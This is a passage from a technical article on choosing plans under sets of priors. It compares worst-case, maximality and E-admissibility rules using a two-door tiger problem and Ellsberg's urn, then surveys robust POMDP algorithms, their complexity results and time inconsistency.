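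Plan 2/4 stays only because the comparison uses different priors for different plans. At a prior of 0.7, it is worth 5.27 and plan 2/3 is worth 5.38. Under Peter Walley's rule, *maximality*, the planner compares options under the same prior and discards an option if one other option is better under every prior in the set. Plan 2/3 beats plan 2/4 by 0.84 at a prior of 0.3 and by 0.10 at 0.7, so the planner discards plan 2/4. The planner would pay up to 0.10 to swap plan 2/4 for plan 2/3.

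The third rule is *E-admissibility*, which Isaac Levi defended and which Troffaes also traces to I. J. Good. The planner keeps an option only if it is best under at least one prior in the set. For the two doors this leaves 3/2, 3/3 and 2/3, the same three options that maximality leaves.

| Rule | What the planner does | Result for the two doors |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Chooses the d with the highest low(d) | 3/3 |
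| Best-case | Chooses the d with the highest high(d) | 2/3 or 3/2 |
| Hurwicz's mix | Chooses the d with the highest η · low(d) + (1 − η) · high(d) | 3/3 if η is above 0.13, otherwise 2/3 or 3/2 |
| Minimax regret | Chooses the d for which the maximum over p of [maxₑ E_p(e) − E_p(d)] is lowest | 3/3 |
| Interval dominance | Drops d if some e has low(e) > high(d) | 3/3, 2/3, 3/2, 2/4 and 4/2 stay |
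| Maximality | Drops d if some e has E_p(e) > E_p(d) for every p | 3/3, 2/3 and 3/2 stay |
| E-admissibility | Keeps d if there is a p with E_p(d) ≥ E_p(e) for every e | 3/3, 2/3 and 3/2 stay |

Troffaes proves which of the rules imply others. A best-case choice is always E-admissible, because no rival can be worth more at the prior where that choice reaches its highest value. An E-admissible option is always maximal, because no rival beats it under the prior that makes it best, and a maximal option always survives interval dominance. A worst-case choice need not be E-admissible, but it is always maximal, since a rival that was better under every prior would also have a higher lowest value.

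The one practical use of interval dominance, the lenient rule, is to shorten the list of options before a planner applies a stricter test. Any option that interval dominance removes would also fail the stricter tests. With twenty options, it takes 40 calculations, for the lowest and highest value of each, while maximality takes 380, one for each ordered pair.

### Where maximality and E-admissibility part

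*Finite Approximations To Coherent Choice* (Troffaes, 2007) sets out the only difference between E-admissibility and maximality. An option is E-admissible if a single prior in the set makes it at least as good as all its rivals. It is maximal if, for each rival, some prior in the set makes it at least as good as that rival, and the prior may differ from rival to rival.

His coin, whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, shows the difference. A person chooses among six options with these payoffs:

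| Option | Heads | Tails | Lowest value | Highest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

The worst-case rule and minimax regret both select option 5, and the best-case rule selects option 2. Interval dominance removes only option 4. Maximality also removes option 6, which is worse than option 1 throughout the range. That leaves options 1, 2, 3 and 5, of which only 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible.

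Option 5 fails the last test because another option is better at every probability of heads. Option 2 is better when that probability is below 0.4125, and option 3 is better when it is above 0.35. Option 5 still passes the pairwise test because neither of these options is better over the whole range.

A person who randomly takes option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 with probability 0.8 has an expected payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is 0.05 more than option 5 gives. Troffaes takes this as a reason to doubt that option 5 is optimal. The objection does not apply to E-admissibility. If every random mixture of the options is available, maximality and E-admissibility always agree on a prior set that comes from lower bounds. They also agree when there are only two options.

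A cautious planner can do much better by choosing between options at random. In an example from Utkin and Augustin, there are three states, and an expert says only that the third has a probability of at most 0.3 and that the average state number is at most 2. One option yields 6, 3 and 1 in the three states, and the other yields 2, 7 and 4. Their lowest expected values are 3 and 2. Choosing the first with probability 5/8 and the second with probability 3/8 raises the lowest expected value to 3.79. With a caution parameter of 0.6, which puts weight 0.6 on the lowest expected value and 0.4 on the highest, the best mixture chooses the first option with probability 8/9 and scores 4.29, while the two options alone score 4.2 and 4.0.

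Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues found another case where the rules differ, even when mixtures are available. It arises when the prior set leaves out part of its boundary, as it would if the advisers had said "more than 0.3" instead of "at least 0.3". If there are also infinitely many options, one of them can survive every pairwise comparison without being best under any prior in the set.

### Ellsberg's urn

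The worst-case rule owes much of its standing to a thought experiment in the economist Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You choose between bets I and II on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, and then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
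|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | black | 0 to 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| IV | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, but no single prior can justify both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more probable than black. Preferring IV to III implies that "black or yellow" is more probable than "red or yellow", and therefore that black is more probable than red. The pattern also violates the *sure-thing principle*, an axiom of Savage's theory of rational choice. Under that principle, if two options have the same payoff in some event, the size of that payoff should not affect the choice between them. Here the two pairs differ only in the payoff for a yellow ball, which is the same for both bets in each pair.

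Ellsberg put such choices to colleagues and gave them time to reconsider. Some never broke the axioms, including the economists Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson. Others, including Savage when Ellsberg wrote, broke them and kept to their choices after seeing the conflict. These were informal conversations, but laboratory experiments from the 1960s on regularly found the same pattern.

Rules that use only the payoffs can't explain the common pattern, because every bet has a worst payoff of $0 and a best payoff of $100. The worst-case rule over a set of priors does explain it. This rule picks bet I over bet II, because their lowest chances of winning are 1/3 and 0, and bet IV over bet III, because theirs are 2/3 and 1/3. The best-case rule gives the opposite pattern, which Ellsberg also observed but less often. Minimax regret gives a tie in both pairs, since the largest regret is 1/3 of the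 prize for every bet. Maximality and E-admissibility permit both bets in each pair, so they allow the common pattern and every other one.

Ellsberg did not think that people expect the worst. His summary for the RAND Corporation describes people who act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. In his rule, a person scores each option by

ρ · (its value at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) · low(d),

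where ρ is the person's confidence in the estimate. Any ρ below 1 produces the common pattern when the estimate gives each colour a probability of one third.

This is the worst-case rule over a smaller set, in which every prior has moved part of the way toward the estimate. If the larger set contains every possible prior, the smaller one is a contamination set with ε = 1 − ρ. A planner that uses the worst-case rule with bounds of 0.3 on each door therefore behaves like someone who gives the even prior 60 percent weight and is fully pessimistic about the other 40 percent.

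### The axioms that lead to the worst-case rule

Savage showed that anyone whose choices satisfy his axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with a single prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved a similar result for the worst-case rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). They consider preferences between *acts*, each of which specifies a lottery over outcomes for each state. Mixing two acts in some proportion means mixing their lotteries in that proportion in each state.

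| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | The person can compare any two acts, and the preferences are transitive. |
| Certainty-independence | The person prefers f to g exactly when they prefer a mixture of f and h to the same mixture of g and h, for every h that is the same in all states. |
| Continuity | If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse than g. |
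| Monotonicity | If f is at least as good as g in every state, f is at least as good as g. |
| Uncertainty aversion | If the person is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as f. |
| Non-degeneracy | The person is not indifferent between all acts. |

The theorem is that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there is a utility function and a closed, convex set of priors such that the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. If the sixth axiom also holds, the preferences determine the set uniquely.

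Certainty-independence replaces the ordinary *independence* axiom, in which h can be any act. A betting ticket that pays 1 if the tiger is on the left has a lowest expected value of 0.3, as does one that pays 1 if the tiger is on the right, so the planner is indifferent between them. Mixing the left ticket in equal parts with a right ticket gives an act that pays 0.5 wherever the tiger is. Mixing the right ticket with another right ticket gives the same right ticket, still worth 0.3. Ordinary independence requires the planner to remain indifferent, but under the worst-case rule the planner prefers the first mixture by 0.2.

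The ranking changed because the left and right tickets *hedge* each other. If the planner instead mixes each ticket in equal parts with a certain payment of 0.4, both mixtures are worth 0.35 and the ranking stays the same. Gilboa and Schmeidler object to ordinary independence because it leaves no room for hedging, and under their uncertainty-aversion axiom hedging is at worst harmless. Plans can hedge each other in the same way. Plans 2/3 and 3/2 each guarantee only 3.75, but a planner that tosses a fair coin to choose between them gets 4.56 on average, wherever the tiger is.

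The theorem derives the set of priors from a person's choices, so the set describes how they behave and may differ from the bounds they would state. Someone who has wide bounds but is relaxed about this kind of risk might behave as if the set were narrow. A planner that starts from advisers' bounds needs a further argument that the set defined by those bounds should be the same as the one derived from choices.

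The other family of rules instead gives up the axiom that a person can compare every two options. Kikuti and colleagues explain that a person who drops this axiom but keeps independence and continuity prefers one option to another only when it is better under every prior in the set. This is the comparison behind maximality. The two families therefore disagree about whether it is more reasonable to let hedging affect the ranking or to leave some pairs of options unranked.

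Some theorists doubt that either axiom system makes Ellsberg's pattern rational. In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agrees with Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that theories of *ambiguity aversion*, the dislike of unknown probabilities, have not done so. Nehring argues that a rational person should aim for choices that hold up well across the possible priors, and that avoiding unknown probabilities is only a "semi-rational" substitute.

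### The complaint of excessive caution

Utkin and Augustin call the worst-case rule overpessimistic. A planner that uses it compares options only by their value at their worst priors. It would reject a new plan worth 5.10 at a prior of 0.3 and 20 at a prior of 0.7 in favour of 3/3, because 3/3 guarantees 0.06 more.

The bounds may also make no difference to the planner's choice. Even with no bounds, the worst-case choice among the plans is 3/3, because it has the highest payoff in its worse state. Troffaes notes that the worst-case and best-case rules usually pick a single option even in complete ignorance, whereas under the other family of rules better information can only shorten the list of options.

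One reply is that the rule guards against the worst prior, not the worst outcome. A planner that guarded against the worst outcome would leave at once, because any plan that ends in opening a door can end at the tiger. With 3/3, the planner accepts that risk, about half a percent, for an expected reward of 5.16. The rule's caution also depends on the set, so a planner that finds the worst prior implausible should raise its bounds to exclude it. For someone who needs a guarantee, the lowest expected reward across the set is the number that matters. A different objection is that when a plan is carried out in stages, the worst-case choice can change along the way.

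Hurwicz's mix is milder, but the planner has to justify an exact degree of caution, η, and someone who could not defend an exact prior may find this no easier. In the coin example, the planner chooses option 2 if η is below 0.14, option 3 if it is between 0.14 and 0.83, and option 5 if it is above 0.83.

Minimax regret needs no such number, but adding an option that the person doesn't take can change their choice. If only options 3 and 5 are on offer for the coin, the largest regret is 0.07 for option 3 and 0.35 for option 5, so the person chooses option 3. Option 2 is much better than either of them at a heads probability of 0.28. If it is added, the largest regrets become 0.60 for option 3 and 0.53 for option 5, so the person switches to option 5. Ellsberg remarked that a person who acts on regret violates Savage's requirement of a complete ordering. Nehring's position offers a defence,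 since he holds that robust choice legitimately depends on what else is available.

### The complaint of indecision

The planner has to choose one plan, and a list of three leaves that choice open. Kikuti and colleagues, who favour the rules that leave several options, concede that incomparability has a drawback. Moreover, options that the planner can't rank need not be equally good. Suppose someone adds a sure payment of 1 to plan 2/3. Its range becomes 4.75 to 6.38, which still includes 5.16, so the planner can't rank it against 3/3 either. If unranked plans were equally good, plan 2/3 would be as good as 3/3 both with and without the payment, but it is plainly better with the payment.

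The philosopher Adam Elga went further and used a pair of bets to argue that nobody should hold such beliefs in the first place.

Defenders answer that the list reflects what the planner knows. Troffaes suggests treating it as a starting point: if it is too long, the person can investigate further or look for an option that stands out for some other reason. A planner without time for that can apply a second rule to the remaining options. The worst-case rule picks 3/3 from the three E-admissible plans for the two doors. For the coin it picks option 3, which guarantees 2.28. Using the worst-case rule from the beginning would have picked option 5, which guarantees 2.35. Keeping only the E-admissible options first therefore lowers the guarantee by 0.07, but it excludes option 5, which is not best under any prior in the set.

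### When the choice of rule does not matter

An option that is best under every prior in the set has the highest worst-case value and the highest best-case value, so it also has the highest Hurwicz score for any η. It has zero regret under every prior in the set and, ties aside, is the only option left under maximality and E-admissibility. In the two-door problem, this happens when both lower bounds are at least 0.353, because plan 3/3 is best under every prior from 0.353 to 0.647.

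Below that threshold, lowering the bounds increases both the number of E-admissible plans and the planner's maximum possible loss from choosing 3/3 instead of the plan that is best for the right prior.

| Lower bound on each door | E-admissible plans | Largest regret of plan 3/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 3 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 1.30 |
| 0 | 11 | 4.84 |

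When the lower bounds drop from 0.36 to 0.35, the list grows from one plan to three, but choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. At 0.30 the possible loss is still smaller than the penalty for listening once. At 0.10 it is a quarter of what plan 3/3 earns, which gives the planner good reason to ask the advisers for tighter bounds before choosing.

Interval dominance is the exception to the agreement. If the advisers put the probability of "left" between 0.65 and 0.75, plan 2/3 is best under every prior in the set, with values from 5.17 to 5.58. But plan 2/4 reaches 5.57 at the upper end, which is above plan 2/3's minimum, so a planner that compares only the plans' ranges of values would keep plan 2/4.

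## How is one plan computed that holds up under every prior in the set?

The worst-case rule is easy to apply to the two doors because the plans worth considering fit in a short table. Most problems have too many plans to list. With eight actions and three possible observations, there are about 10³⁶ different four-step plans. A usable method has to find the plan with the best guarantee without listing every plan.

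### A game in which nature picks the starting belief

Bovy and colleagues define an *adversarial-belief POMDP* as a POMDP with a set of possible starting beliefs instead of one. Its solution is the plan with the highest worst-case value over the set. They prove that finding this plan is the same as solving a game between the planner and an opponent called *nature*.

The planner plays a zero-sum game against nature. Nature's only move is to choose the initial state, possibly at random, from a list Q of permitted states before the planner acts. The planner doesn't see this choice, and the ordinary rules of the POMDP apply from then on.

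Nature picks the state according to a prior, so the worst prior for a plan is nature's best reply to it. If nature knows the plan, it doesn't need to randomise and can pick the state where the plan is worth least. Randomising matters when each side must choose a strategy without knowing the other's.

### Two linear programs

A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum when the constraints are also weighted sums, and standard software solves such programs quickly. Suppose the planner has a list of plans and knows what each is worth in each state, V(s). Nature's program looks for a prior b on the states in Q that keeps the planner's earnings down:

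make v as small as possible, subject to Σ b(s)V(s) ≤ v for every plan on the list.

The planner's program looks for a probability y for each plan, to be used in a random choice among them:

make v as large as possible, subject to Σ y(plan) · V(s) ≥ v for every state s in Q, where the sum runs over the plans.

No plan earns more than v under the prior b, and the planner's random choice earns at least v on average from any starting state, so v is the most the planner can guarantee on average.

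In the two-door problem, the planner's program puts all the weight on plan 3/3, which is worth 5.16 on either side. A small change makes the random choice necessary. Suppose the left door, when it is safe, pays 12 instead of 10. Only two plans then matter:

| Plan | Worth if tiger is on the left | Worth if tiger is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | 5.16 | 7.15 |
| 2/3 | 6.60 | 4.47 |

If the prior probability of "left" is 0.651, plans 3/3 and 2/3 are both worth 5.85 and every other plan is worth less. If the planner chooses 3/3 with probability 0.517 and 2/3 with probability 0.483, it earns 5.85 on average wherever the tiger is. Plan 3/3 alone guarantees only 5.16, and plan 2/3 alone only 4.47.

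The floor can't be above the ceiling, because under nature's prior the planner's mixture earns at least the floor and at most the ceiling. By the duality theorem for linear programs, the two are always equal. Once both are 5.85, the planner knows that no other plan or mixture has a better guarantee, as long as the planner's list includes every plan that could be best under some prior.

Finding the worst prior and using the best plan for it can fail when the prior found is only approximately the worst, as Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*. The example with the larger prize shows how. At a prior of 0.66, the planner can earn 5.87, only 0.02 more than at the true worst prior. But the best plan there is 2/3 on its own, and its guarantee is 1.39 below that of the mixture. The planner therefore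 has to solve its own program as well as nature's.

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues also approximate the best mixture with the Hedge algorithm, a simple iterative method that keeps a weight for each plan and, each round, raises the weights of the plans that do well against nature's latest choice of prior. With I plans whose results lie within a range of width M, it comes within ε of the best guarantee after at most 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds, rounded up. For the five plans between 4/2 and 2/4 in the original two-door problem, with ε = 0.1, the bound is about 11,300 rounds. With this few plans, a linear program is better.

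The planner can postpone its random choice between plans 3/3 and 2/3 until left sounds first lead by two, because the plans prescribe the same actions up to that point. It then opens the right door with probability 0.483. If it keeps listening instead, it has ruled out plan 2/3 and must follow 3/3 to the end without randomising again. Bovy and colleagues take the general method from a 1953 theorem by the game theorist Harold Kuhn. At each step, the planner keeps only the plans that would have produced its actions so far and randomises among them in proportion to their original weights.

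### With lower bounds, nature controls only the slack

In these programs, nature may choose any distribution over the states in Q. With lower bounds ℓ on the prior, nature can choose only how to divide the slack κ among the states. A plan's value is lowest at a corner of the prior set, where one state gets all the slack, so the planner needs to consider only the starting beliefs ℓ + κ · δₛ, one for each state s. Here δₛ is the distribution with all its probability on s.

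Bovy and colleagues call a finite collection of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations a *multi-environment POMDP*, and here the environments differ only in where they start. Since the sounds and rewards are the same in all of them, the planner still has just one POMDP to solve. It only needs to change the two linear programs. In nature's program, the condition that b(s) is at least zero becomes b(s) ≥ ℓ(s). In the planner's program, the quantity to maximise becomes

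Σ ℓ(s)U(s) + κ · min U(s),

where U(s) is the average worth of the mixture in state s. This is the formula for the lowest expected value of a single plan, applied to a mixture.

In the two-door problem, nature does best by dividing its slack of 0.4 so that the prior falls between 0.353 and 0.647, where plan 3/3 is the planner's best reply. The guarantee is 5.16 with or without the bounds. In the version with the larger prize, the bounds don't change the best mixture either, because nature's prior of 0.651 lies inside the permitted range. But they raise the guarantee of plan 3/3 from 5.16 to 5.76, which makes that plan a better substitute for the mixture.

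In the original problem, if the prior is really 0.7, the robust plan 3/3 has a regret of 0.22 compared with 2/3, the best plan for that prior. If the prior is really 0.3, the planner earns 1.41 more with 3/3 than with 2/3. Someone who thinks that one of these two priors is correct should therefore choose 2/3 only if they are at least 87 percent sure that the prior is 0.7.

### Finding the plans that matter

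The programs need a list of plans, and larger problems need a way to produce a short list of useful ones. Bovy and colleagues adapt *heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI), which Trey Smith and Reid Simmons published in 2004 for POMDPs with a single starting belief. HSVI keeps a lower estimate of the best value at every belief, computed from the plans found so far, and an upper estimate that no plan can exceed. It searches forward from the starting belief, taking the action with the best upper estimate and following the observation that leads to the widest gap between the two estimates. It improves both estimates along the way and repeats the search until the gap at the starting belief is small enough.

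An adversarial-belief POMDP has no single starting belief to search from, so the adapted algorithm, AB-HSVI, keeps asking nature for one:

1. Start with one simple plan for each action, which repeats that action forever, and a rough upper estimate.
2. Solve nature's program for the plans found so far to get the worst starting belief.
3. Run one HSVI search from that belief, which adds plans and tightens both estimates.
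4. Solve nature's program again with the longer list.
5. Stop if the gap between the estimates at the new worst belief is below a chosen tolerance ε. Otherwise go back to step 3.

The planner then solves its own program to get the mixture.

Suppose each search in the two-door problem finds the best plan for its starting belief, though real searches usually don't. With only plan 2/3 on the list, the worst prior is 0.3, and a search from there finds plan 3/2. With both plans on the list, the worst prior is 0.5, where they are worth 4.56. A search from 0.5 finds plan 3/3, which raises the worst value to 5.16. No search from a prior between 0.353 and 0.647 finds a better plan, so the algorithm stops after evaluating three plans.

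When the algorithm stops, the best possible guarantee is less than ε above the one it has found, because no plan can guarantee more than the best value at the final worst belief, and the upper estimate there is less than ε above the lower one. If time runs out earlier, the planner can still use the current list, because each plan on it is worth at least its estimate. The published algorithm requires a discount factor below 1, so it would need changes to handle the undiscounted two-door problem.

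### What the guarantee costs in computing time

One set of tests used RockSample, a standard problem in which a rover on a grid earns 10 for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for sampling a bad one. The rover can check rocks from a distance, but the check is less reliable for rocks farther away. Usually each rock has an even chance of being good. Bovy and colleagues instead fixed the number of good rocks and left open which ones they are, so each possible set of good rocks is one environment. The table shows the results for a three-by-three grid with one good rock.

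| Environments | Best value if the rover knows the environment | Value if it assumes the wrong one | Guarantee of the robust plan | Time for the separate models | Time for the robust plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.31 to 17.65 | −1.35 to −0.84 | 15.55 | 20 s | 42 s |
| 3 | 15.88 to 17.60 | −0.88 to −0.41 | 14.17 | 44 s | 775 s |
| 4 | 17.17 to 18.07 | −1.35 to −0.45 | 14.37 | 44 s | 2,841 s |

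The robust plan earns 5 to 21 percent less than a rover with perfect information would, but far more than a plan for the wrong environment. Computing it takes 2 times as long as solving the models separately, rising to 18 and then 65 times as long as environments are added. With five environments, the algorithm hadn't finished after an hour, when it could guarantee 10.94 with a remaining gap of 5.16.

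The comparison with separate models overstates how much time is added by guarding against the worst prior. In a separate model, the rover knows from the start which rock is good and never has to check one. Much of the extra time probably goes into working out when to check, which would also be necessary with an exact even prior over the environments. The paper gives no timings for that case.

Running time depends on more than the number of environments. On a four-by-four grid with two rocks, the algorithm took 131 seconds when the rocks were next to the rover and 1,589 seconds when they were in far corners. The paper's main text says that treating the rocks as an adversarial starting belief was usually faster than treating them as separate environments, but in the appendix timings, separate environments were faster in five of seven cases.

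In the endangered-bird problem, invented experts disagree about which protective measures work, how reliably observers count the birds, or both. The algorithm finished within an hour in five of seven randomly generated cases when the experts disagreed only about the counting, in two of seven when they disagreed only about the measures, and in one of seven when they disagreed about both. These results fit the paper's conclusion that uncertain sensors are easier to handle than uncertain effects, but seven cases of each kind is a small sample.

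If the experts also disagree about rewards, they must use the same scale. Otherwise an expert may determine the worst case the planner guards against only because their units give the smallest numbers.

### Many more models, without a known gap

Another method scales to larger problems but gives up the known gap. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) studies almost the same problem. In a *hidden-model POMDP*, the true model is one of finitely many, fixed at the start and unknown to the planner. The paper's algorithm, RFPG, represents a plan as a *finite-state controller*, a machine with a fixed number of memory states that chooses actions, possibly at random, based on its memory state and the latest observation. Plan 3/3 needs five memory states, one for each lead from −2 to 2.

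RFPG uses a verification program to find the model in which the current controller does worst. It then changes the controller's probabilities in small steps that improve the controller's value in that model, and searches for the worst model again. The verification program groups together all models in which an action has the same effect in a given state, which takes much less work than checking the models one by one if they are mostly alike.

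This let RFPG handle a problem with about 131,000 models. The full sets were too large for existing solvers, so the researchers ran those solvers on random samples of ten models. One baseline solved each of the ten separately and kept the most robust plan. Another put an even prior on the ten and optimised the average. In the problem with 131,000 models, the best baseline's worst-case value was 36 percent behind RFPG's. When RFPG also saw only ten models, it was still 26 percent ahead of the best baseline on the full set. On the ten-model samples, however, at least one baseline kept up with RFPG in two of the six problems.

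The verification step gives an exact worst-case value for the controller that RFPG returns, so its guarantee is as reliable as one from AB-HSVI. But it doesn't show how much better another controller could be. Improving the plan in one model can make it worse in another, so the worst-case value can fall from one round to the next. The algorithm therefore keeps the best controller it has seen. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two methods on the same problems. Bovy and colleagues left this for later work because the methods appeared at about the same time.

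### Uncertain sensors and uncertain effects

Lower bounds on a prior assume that the rest of the model is known exactly. If the sensor is uncertain but someone can list a few possible sensors, the same method works, because the planner can include the sensor's identity in the state. Suppose the sounds in the two-door problem are right with probability 0.85 or 0.80, and the planner knows only that the 0.85 sensor has a probability of at least 0.5. Plan 3/3 is worth 5.16 with the 0.85 sensor and 3.46 with the other, so its guaranteed value is 0.5 × 5.16 + 0.5 × 3.46 = 4.31. Bovy and colleagues prove that any multi-environment POMDP can be rewritten in this way as a problem with an adversarial starting belief, and that the reverse also holds when nature may pick any distribution over a list of states.

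A *robust POMDP* is more general because each transition or observation probability may lie anywhere in a set, often an interval, so there are infinitely many models. Most algorithms for robust POMDPs assume that the set is rectangular, which here means that the probabilities for each state and action can vary separately from the rest. This lets the planner compute the worst case one step at a time.

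Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, use this assumption with probability intervals. Their method finds a controller for one model, finds the model in the set that is worst for that controller, and repeats the process with that worst model. A neural network with memory learns from plans made for the successive worst models. The method then extracts a finite-state controller from the network, which lets it calculate the exact worst case. On four test problems it was competitive with the best earlier solver and sometimes better. If every new controller improved on the last, the procedure would settle at a plan that no small change improves, but with a neural network even this isn't guaranteed.

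### Whether nature chooses once or at every step

An unknown probability may be fixed or may change while the plan is under way. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, illustrate this with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown probability that stays the same throughout the flight. Wind also makes it drift, with a probability that changes from moment to moment. Some cases fall in between, such as a city that tries out several positions for its drone monitors and then leaves them in place.

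In 2005 Garud Iyengar proved that, when the planner sees the state and the set is rectangular, nature does no more damage by choosing repeatedly than by choosing once. The best robust plan then needs no memory, so the planner behaves the same way each time a state recurs and nature gains nothing by changing its choice. Under partial observability the planner needs memory, so its behaviour in a given state depends on what it has seen, and nature can exploit that by choosing again. In a small rectangular example from the 2024 paper, the best guarantee is 66⅔ if nature chooses once and 65½ if it can choose again.

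The gap can be larger in the two-door problem. Suppose the microphone is biased, so that the probability of a left sound is up to 0.05 too high or too low, wherever the tiger is. With a full bias to the left, sounds are correct with probability 0.90 if the tiger is on the left and 0.80 if it is on the right. Plan 3/3 is worth 6.11 in the first case and 3.46 in the second. If nature must fix the bias before the tiger's door is settled, the worst case is a full left bias and a prior of 0.3 on "left", which makes the plan worth 0.3 × 6.11 + 0.7 × 3.46 = 4.26. If nature can set the bias before every sound, based on where the tiger is, it always biases the microphone away from the tiger. Every sound is then correct with probability 0.80, and the plan is worth only 3.46.

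If a planner assumes that nature can change the lean when the lean is fixed, its guarantee is valid but 0.80 too low, and it may choose a more cautious plan than it needs. Assuming a fixed lean when nature can change it is a more serious mistake, because the planner then relies on a guarantee that doesn't hold.

The planner's guarantee also depends on whether nature sees the planner's action before choosing. In another example from the 2024 paper, the planner has two actions, and nature sets a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9. The most harmful p is 0.1 for one action and 0.9 for the other. If nature sees the action first, the planner can guarantee only 30. If nature has to choose p first, its best choice is 0.5, and the planner can guarantee 150 by picking an action at random.

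Researchers haven't always noticed which of these problems they were solving. The paper classifies six earlier methods. Four assume that nature moves second and can change its choice, and two assume that it moves first and chooses once. Soroush Saghafian's description of one of the four assumes a fixed unknown model, but the algorithm solves the problem for a model that can change.

Lower bounds on a prior describe fixed uncertainty, because nature distributes the remaining probability once, before the first observation. AB-HSVI and RFPG both treat it as fixed. A method that lets nature change its choice over time would give a lower guarantee than necessary if applied to the prior.

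### What can be computed at all

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) shows that when an adversary chooses the model, planning for a limited number of steps stays in PSPACE, as it does for ordinary POMDPs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Without a limit on the steps, no algorithm can find the best plan in every POMDP, even with one exact prior, so the lower bounds don't cause that difficulty.

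*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) studies plans with restricted memory, which may depend on the time but not on the full history, in problems where the environments differ in their sensors. Finding the best such plan is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The proof uses problems only five steps long.

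When the sets are rectangular and nature can change over time, the difficulty of computing a robust plan depends on what the planner can see. If it sees the state, a robust plan is little harder to compute than an ordinary one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the subject, shows that the standard step-by-step method still works. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that, for a fixed discount factor, a related method finds the best plan in polynomial time when nature can choose separately for each state and action.

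Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) prove in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that if the planner doesn't see the state, the problem is equivalent to a game between two players who may both have incomplete information. They study goals such as reaching a target or never entering a danger zone, and use known results about these games to classify the problems.

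| Question | Planner sees the state | Planner doesn't see the state |
|---|---|---|
| Can it avoid danger with certainty? | Linear time | Exponential time |
| Can it reach the target with probability 1? | Linear time | Exponential time if nature sees the state, otherwise unknown |
| Can it reach the target with at least a given probability? | No polynomial method known, but anyone can check a solution quickly | No algorithm can always decide |

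The last row covers requirements such as "reach the charging station with probability at least 0.95 whatever the wind does". A designer can still verify that a particular finite-state controller meets the requirement. But if a search finds no such controller, the designer can't in general tell whether none exists or the search was too short.

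## Does the worst-case plan remain best while it is carried out?

The planner calculates the guarantee of plan 3/3 before the first sound. If it recalculates after each sound, it may find that another plan now has a better guarantee, even though the original plan already provided for everything it has heard. This is called *time inconsistency*, and it can happen to a planner that applies the worst-case rule to a set of priors, but never to one with a single prior.

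### Why one prior never reverses a plan

With a single prior, the expected value of a plan is a sum over the possible observations:

value of the plan = Σ P(o) · (expected value of what the plan does after o).

The planner's instructions for a left sound appear in one term of this sum, and its instructions for a right sound appear in another. The planner can therefore choose each set separately, and the best set for each term is also best under the updated belief. So the instructions it chose in advance for a left sound are still best after it hears one.

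The guarantee is the lowest value this sum takes under any prior in the set. The same prior determines every term, and a prior that makes one term small may make another large. Once the observation arrives, only one term is left, and the worst prior for that term may not be the worst for the whole sum.

A reversal can occur even without an observation. De Cooman and Troffaes (2003), in *Dynamic Programming for Discrete-Time Systems with Uncertain Gain*, give an example with two possible states and complete ignorance about which is true. A system takes a fixed first step and then one of two second steps, β or γ.

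| | Gain in state 1 | Gain in state 2 | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, then β | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| First step, then γ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| β alone | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| γ alone | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Before the first step, the worst-case rule selects γ, because γ loses only in the state where the first step gains. After the first step, a planner that compares only future outcomes selects β, because it no longer counts the gain that would offset γ's loss.

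### A mild reversal with the two doors

After one left sound, the probability that the tiger is on the left lies between 0.708 and 0.930. To keep to plan 3/3, the planner must now listen until it has heard two more left sounds than right, or four more right sounds than left, counting from this point. This is plan 2/4, and its lowest expected value is 5.32. Switching to plan 2/3 would raise the lowest expected value to 5.41.

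Both figures come from the prior of 0.3, which is the worst prior after the planner hears a left sound. A planner with that exact prior would have chosen plan 3/2 at the start, and that plan continues in the same way after a left sound. After a right sound, the worst prior is 0.7 and the planner prefers the mirror image, but no single prior would lead a planner to make both switches.

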